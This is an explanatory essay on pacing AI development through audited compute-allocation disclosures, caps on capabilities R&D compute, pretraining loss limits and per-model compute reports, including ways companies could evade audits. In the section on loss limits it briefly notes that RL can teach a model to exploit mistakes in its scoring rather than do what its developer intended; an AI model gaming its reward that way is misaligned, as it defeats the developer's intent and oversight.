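The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should check the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) turned this proposal into a procedure.

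1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the GPU-hours and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also lists the code, the data and any AI agents that the job started. For inference, it lists the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
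3. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate the jobs that improve capabilities from those that don't. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes downtime, spare chips and new racks that haven't started work.
4. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor checks the result.

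The conversion in the second step can change the split a lot. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 Blackwell chips and serves customers from 100,000 H100s. Research takes 50% of the compute in raw GPU-hours. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an H100, so research takes 71% after conversion.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

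| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the compute that improves capabilities, which falls from 66% to 20%.

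The "before" column is realistic. Non-capabilities research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or about 6%. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company's stock market filing puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

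That filing is a useful precedent because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their splits first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties.

### What a cap would do

In the example, capabilities research keeps 30% of its former compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that gives an idea of the effect:

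rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Cutting compute to 30% would slow progress to 58% of its former rate if labor stayed the same. But AI agents, which also run on the company's chips, now do much of the labor. If the cap reduced labor in the same proportion, progress would fall to 30%.

METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers have more ideas to test, which gives the company a reason to buy more R&D compute too. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the speed-up to below 50% and makes a limit on R&D compute look more effective. The model's exponents are rough, but the argument holds as long as experiments and labor both matter.

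A percentage cap still lets research compute grow as a company's total compute grows. Suppose capabilities research falls from 66% to 15% of the total, a 4.4-fold cut, and total compute grows fourfold a year, about OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025. Research compute would return to its original level in about 13 months. Similarly, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

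Ending the cap could also cause a sudden jump in compute for capabilities research. In the example, a company that returned to its old split would have 3.3 times as much as under the cap.

The main alternative to a compute cap is a deployment lag, under which a company may use only older models for its AI research, for example those at least six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long term. A lag wouldn't directly limit how much RL a company could run, as long as the company didn't use recent models to help with the research.

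### What counts as capabilities work

A cap gives companies a reason to classify their work as something else. Dean and Larsen therefore count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Under their rule:

- RL counts, because it trains a more capable model. Generating rollouts is a form of internal inference and counts because it serves that training.
- Generating or filtering synthetic data counts.
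- Internal use of a model counts when it supports capabilities work, as a coding agent does when it writes training software. Running a model for safety tests doesn't count unless the work has significant benefits for capabilities.
- Serving a customer counts only if the output later feeds into training, directly or in paraphrase.

This avoids the EU's exclusion for distillation, because the RL of specialist models counts even if the developer only uses them as teachers.

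Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, and would be easy to apply and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend their remaining compute on safety, and lets them keep serving outsiders, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

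They would therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They don't mind how the definition treats jobs that use very little compute. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies a job, even if those experts disagree about how much the job helps. If the exclusions proved too hard to judge, a regulator could drop one or both.

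These exclusions would be hard to apply to RL. A company might use RL to make its model better at filling in spreadsheets and call this product development, but the model could also become better at long tasks in general. If Ord is right that RL mainly improves performance on the tasks it covers, excluding the run would do little harm. Westover and Sheffield prefer overcounting, which suggests that the company should have to show that the run was narrow before excluding it.

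### Checking the split

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). According to Lifland, an auditor must confirm that the compute in the logs went where the company says it did. The auditor must also make sure that there is no other compute, since a company could move forbidden work to chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

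For the second job, an auditor could compare the company's total with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They cover the compute each developer uses rather than owns, which matters because some developers rent most of their chips. An auditor could use such estimates to detect a large hidden cluster but not a small one.

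The random sample of 30 projects helps readers detect misclassified research. The company picks projects with probability proportional to their compute, so if a tenth of the compute it labels as non-capabilities research was misclassified, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2% was misclassified, the chance is 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassification from a short description.

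Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure could withstand a company that was trying to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more. An error of that size would weaken a cap but not make it pointless. Nobody has built such a system, so a trial at one company would be more useful than further argument about the figure.

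Anthropic plans something close to a trial, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would check its metrics, including its compute allocation. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to Anthropic's own account of its measurements.

### Why RL looks like serving users

An auditor who didn't trust the company's logs would have to monitor the chips directly. Pretraining should be relatively easy to recognise this way, because thousands of chips work on the same update and constantly exchange results. RL is much harder, because most of the chips are doing inference. In the GLM-5 run that Chen and colleagues described, three quarters of the chips only generated text, and an auditor who had only a record of their arithmetic could easily have mistaken them for part of a chatbot service.

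A chip that serves customers may use the same weights for weeks, while a chip that generates rollouts for reinforcement learning (RL) gets new ones every few updates. A monitoring device could periodically fingerprint the weights without revealing them and report how often the fingerprint changed. This would detect the usual kind of RL, in which generation and training happen together.

It wouldn't detect training done in large, separate batches. A developer could have a fixed model write two trillion tokens over several weeks, keep the best tenth and train on it later, as in the loop of repeated distillation that Ord described. Until the training began, the developer's chips would behave just like chips that serve customers. The only difference would be where the answers went, which can't be determined by measuring the chips.

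Customers' requests raise the same problem. Lifland points out that a company could have its publicly available model do AI research as if for an outside customer, then use the results internally. It could also use another company's model. In Dean and Larsen's second example, 51% of compute goes to serving customers, so disguised research could use a small fraction of that compute and still be large compared with the 19% that remains for capabilities R&D.

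The log entry that records whether an output is used in training is therefore the most important one for RL, and also the easiest to falsify. An auditor could work backward from a training run's dataset, asking for the log entry behind each sample of generated text. Missing entries would suggest unrecorded inference. Companies could do this with software alone, whereas fingerprinting weights would require trusted equipment on every relevant chip and so is further off.

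### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the results of pretraining instead of the compute used for it. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone.

Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit wouldn't become weaker as better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss. For this reason, Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute.

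However, loss limits don't restrict RL. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have allowed GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss as o3 but was far less capable.

Pachocki acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining. He also said that labs are hard to compare, that loss is weakly connected to tests that anyone can act on, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

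Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could manipulate it, and a limit would push them towards more RL. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that RL has its own alignment problems. RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing what its developer wanted. A safety limit that moved compute from pretraining to RL could therefore make each model riskier, even as it slowed the growth of capabilities.

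The shift could be large even if RL compute didn't grow. Suppose a developer's RL uses 10% as much compute as its pretraining, and better methods cut the pretraining compute needed to reach the limit to a third each year. If RL compute stayed constant, its share would rise from 9% to 23% after one year and 47% after two. In practice, the developer would probably use much of the saved compute for RL, raising its share further.

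Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, although they prefer other ways of pacing. They think a limit would slow progress and establish a standard that labs could add to later. They don't think comparing labs would be a serious obstacle, because a third party could prepare one dataset and test every company's models on it. That party would have to keep the dataset secret, or developers could train on it.

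A greater concern is that a developer could manipulate pretraining to hide some of its model's ability. To check for this, auditors would have to read the pretraining code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or a legitimate choice.

They also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit kept companies from using them. A company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with help from AI, which makes the concern pressing. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

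They accept that a loss limit is also incomplete. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems despite the limit. They don't think this makes the proposal harmful, and they suggest adding limits on progress outside pretraining later. A cap on capabilities R&D would cover both pretraining and post-training from the start and wouldn't favor RL over pretraining, but it would be harder to audit than a single loss figure.

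### A report on each model

None of these disclosures would reveal a model's post-training share. Dean and Larsen combine pretraining and RL in one category, a loss figure leaves out RL, and the EU's notification gives one total. A regulator that wanted the share would need a short report on each model listing the compute used in each stage.

The table is an example of what such a report could contain. It uses the earlier hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, except that the developer moves a sixth of the pretraining into a separate mid-training stage, adds some supervised fine-tuning and synthetic data, and generates five rollout tokens for each one it trains on.

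| Field | Example, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training of a base model from another company | None |
| Pretraining | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Mid-training or continued pretraining | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data for mid-training | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 × 10²² |
| RL: training on rollouts | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| RL: generating the rollouts the trainer used | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| RL: generating discarded rollouts | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
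| Training of teacher or specialist models | None |

Separate fields let the regulator apply its own definitions. If it treats mid-training as pretraining and leaves out the discarded rollouts and synthetic data, the post-training share is 12%. If it includes both and assigns the synthetic data to pretraining, the share is 21%. If it treats mid-training and its synthetic data as post-training, the share is 37%. A developer that reported only a percentage could choose whichever of these figures suited it.

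The field for teacher models matters just as much. If the developer had also distilled from specialists whose RL took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including that compute would raise the share from 21% to 40%. Where several models learn from the same teacher, each report should give the teacher's full compute and name the other models, so that nobody counts it twice.

The report should also give the type of chip and the GPU-hours for each stage, so that a regulator can check the FLOP figures. In the example, RL takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 9 million GPU-hours on H800 chips running at 10% of peak speed. A developer that left out the discarded rollouts would report half as many FLOP for the same hours, which implies that the chips ran at 5% of peak. That is at the bottom of the range Denain and Wu assume for RL, so a regulator would have reason to ask why the speed was so low.

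Such a report should take little extra work in the EU, where developers already have to add up the compute used in each stage to estimate the total. Companies in California would have to start reporting compute, but they already have to calculate the same total to know whether the law applies to them. The main new task is counting discarded rollouts, and the software that generates them can easily count their tokens.

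Secrecy is a more serious objection. A competitor could learn from the full table how much a successful developer spends on RL and how much of its generated text it throws away, and so avoid some expensive experiments. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety standards outweighed this.

A regulator could receive the full report in confidence and publish only the total compute, to one significant figure, and the post-training share as a broad band, such as 10–25% or 25–50%. DeepSeek and Cursor have volunteered figures about that precise, so publishing a band is unlikely to harm developers much. The number of parameters and training tokens would be more useful to a competitor. A regulator doesn't need them to calculate the share, though its auditors might want them to check the FLOP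 figures.

Publishing the compute totals for each stage a year after a model's release would be a reasonable compromise between confidentiality and disclosure. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so competitors would gain less, and researchers could still compare successive models to measure how fast RL compute is growing relative to pretraining compute. Keeping everything confidential would be simpler, but outsiders would have to guess, and even careful outsiders overestimated Claude's compute.
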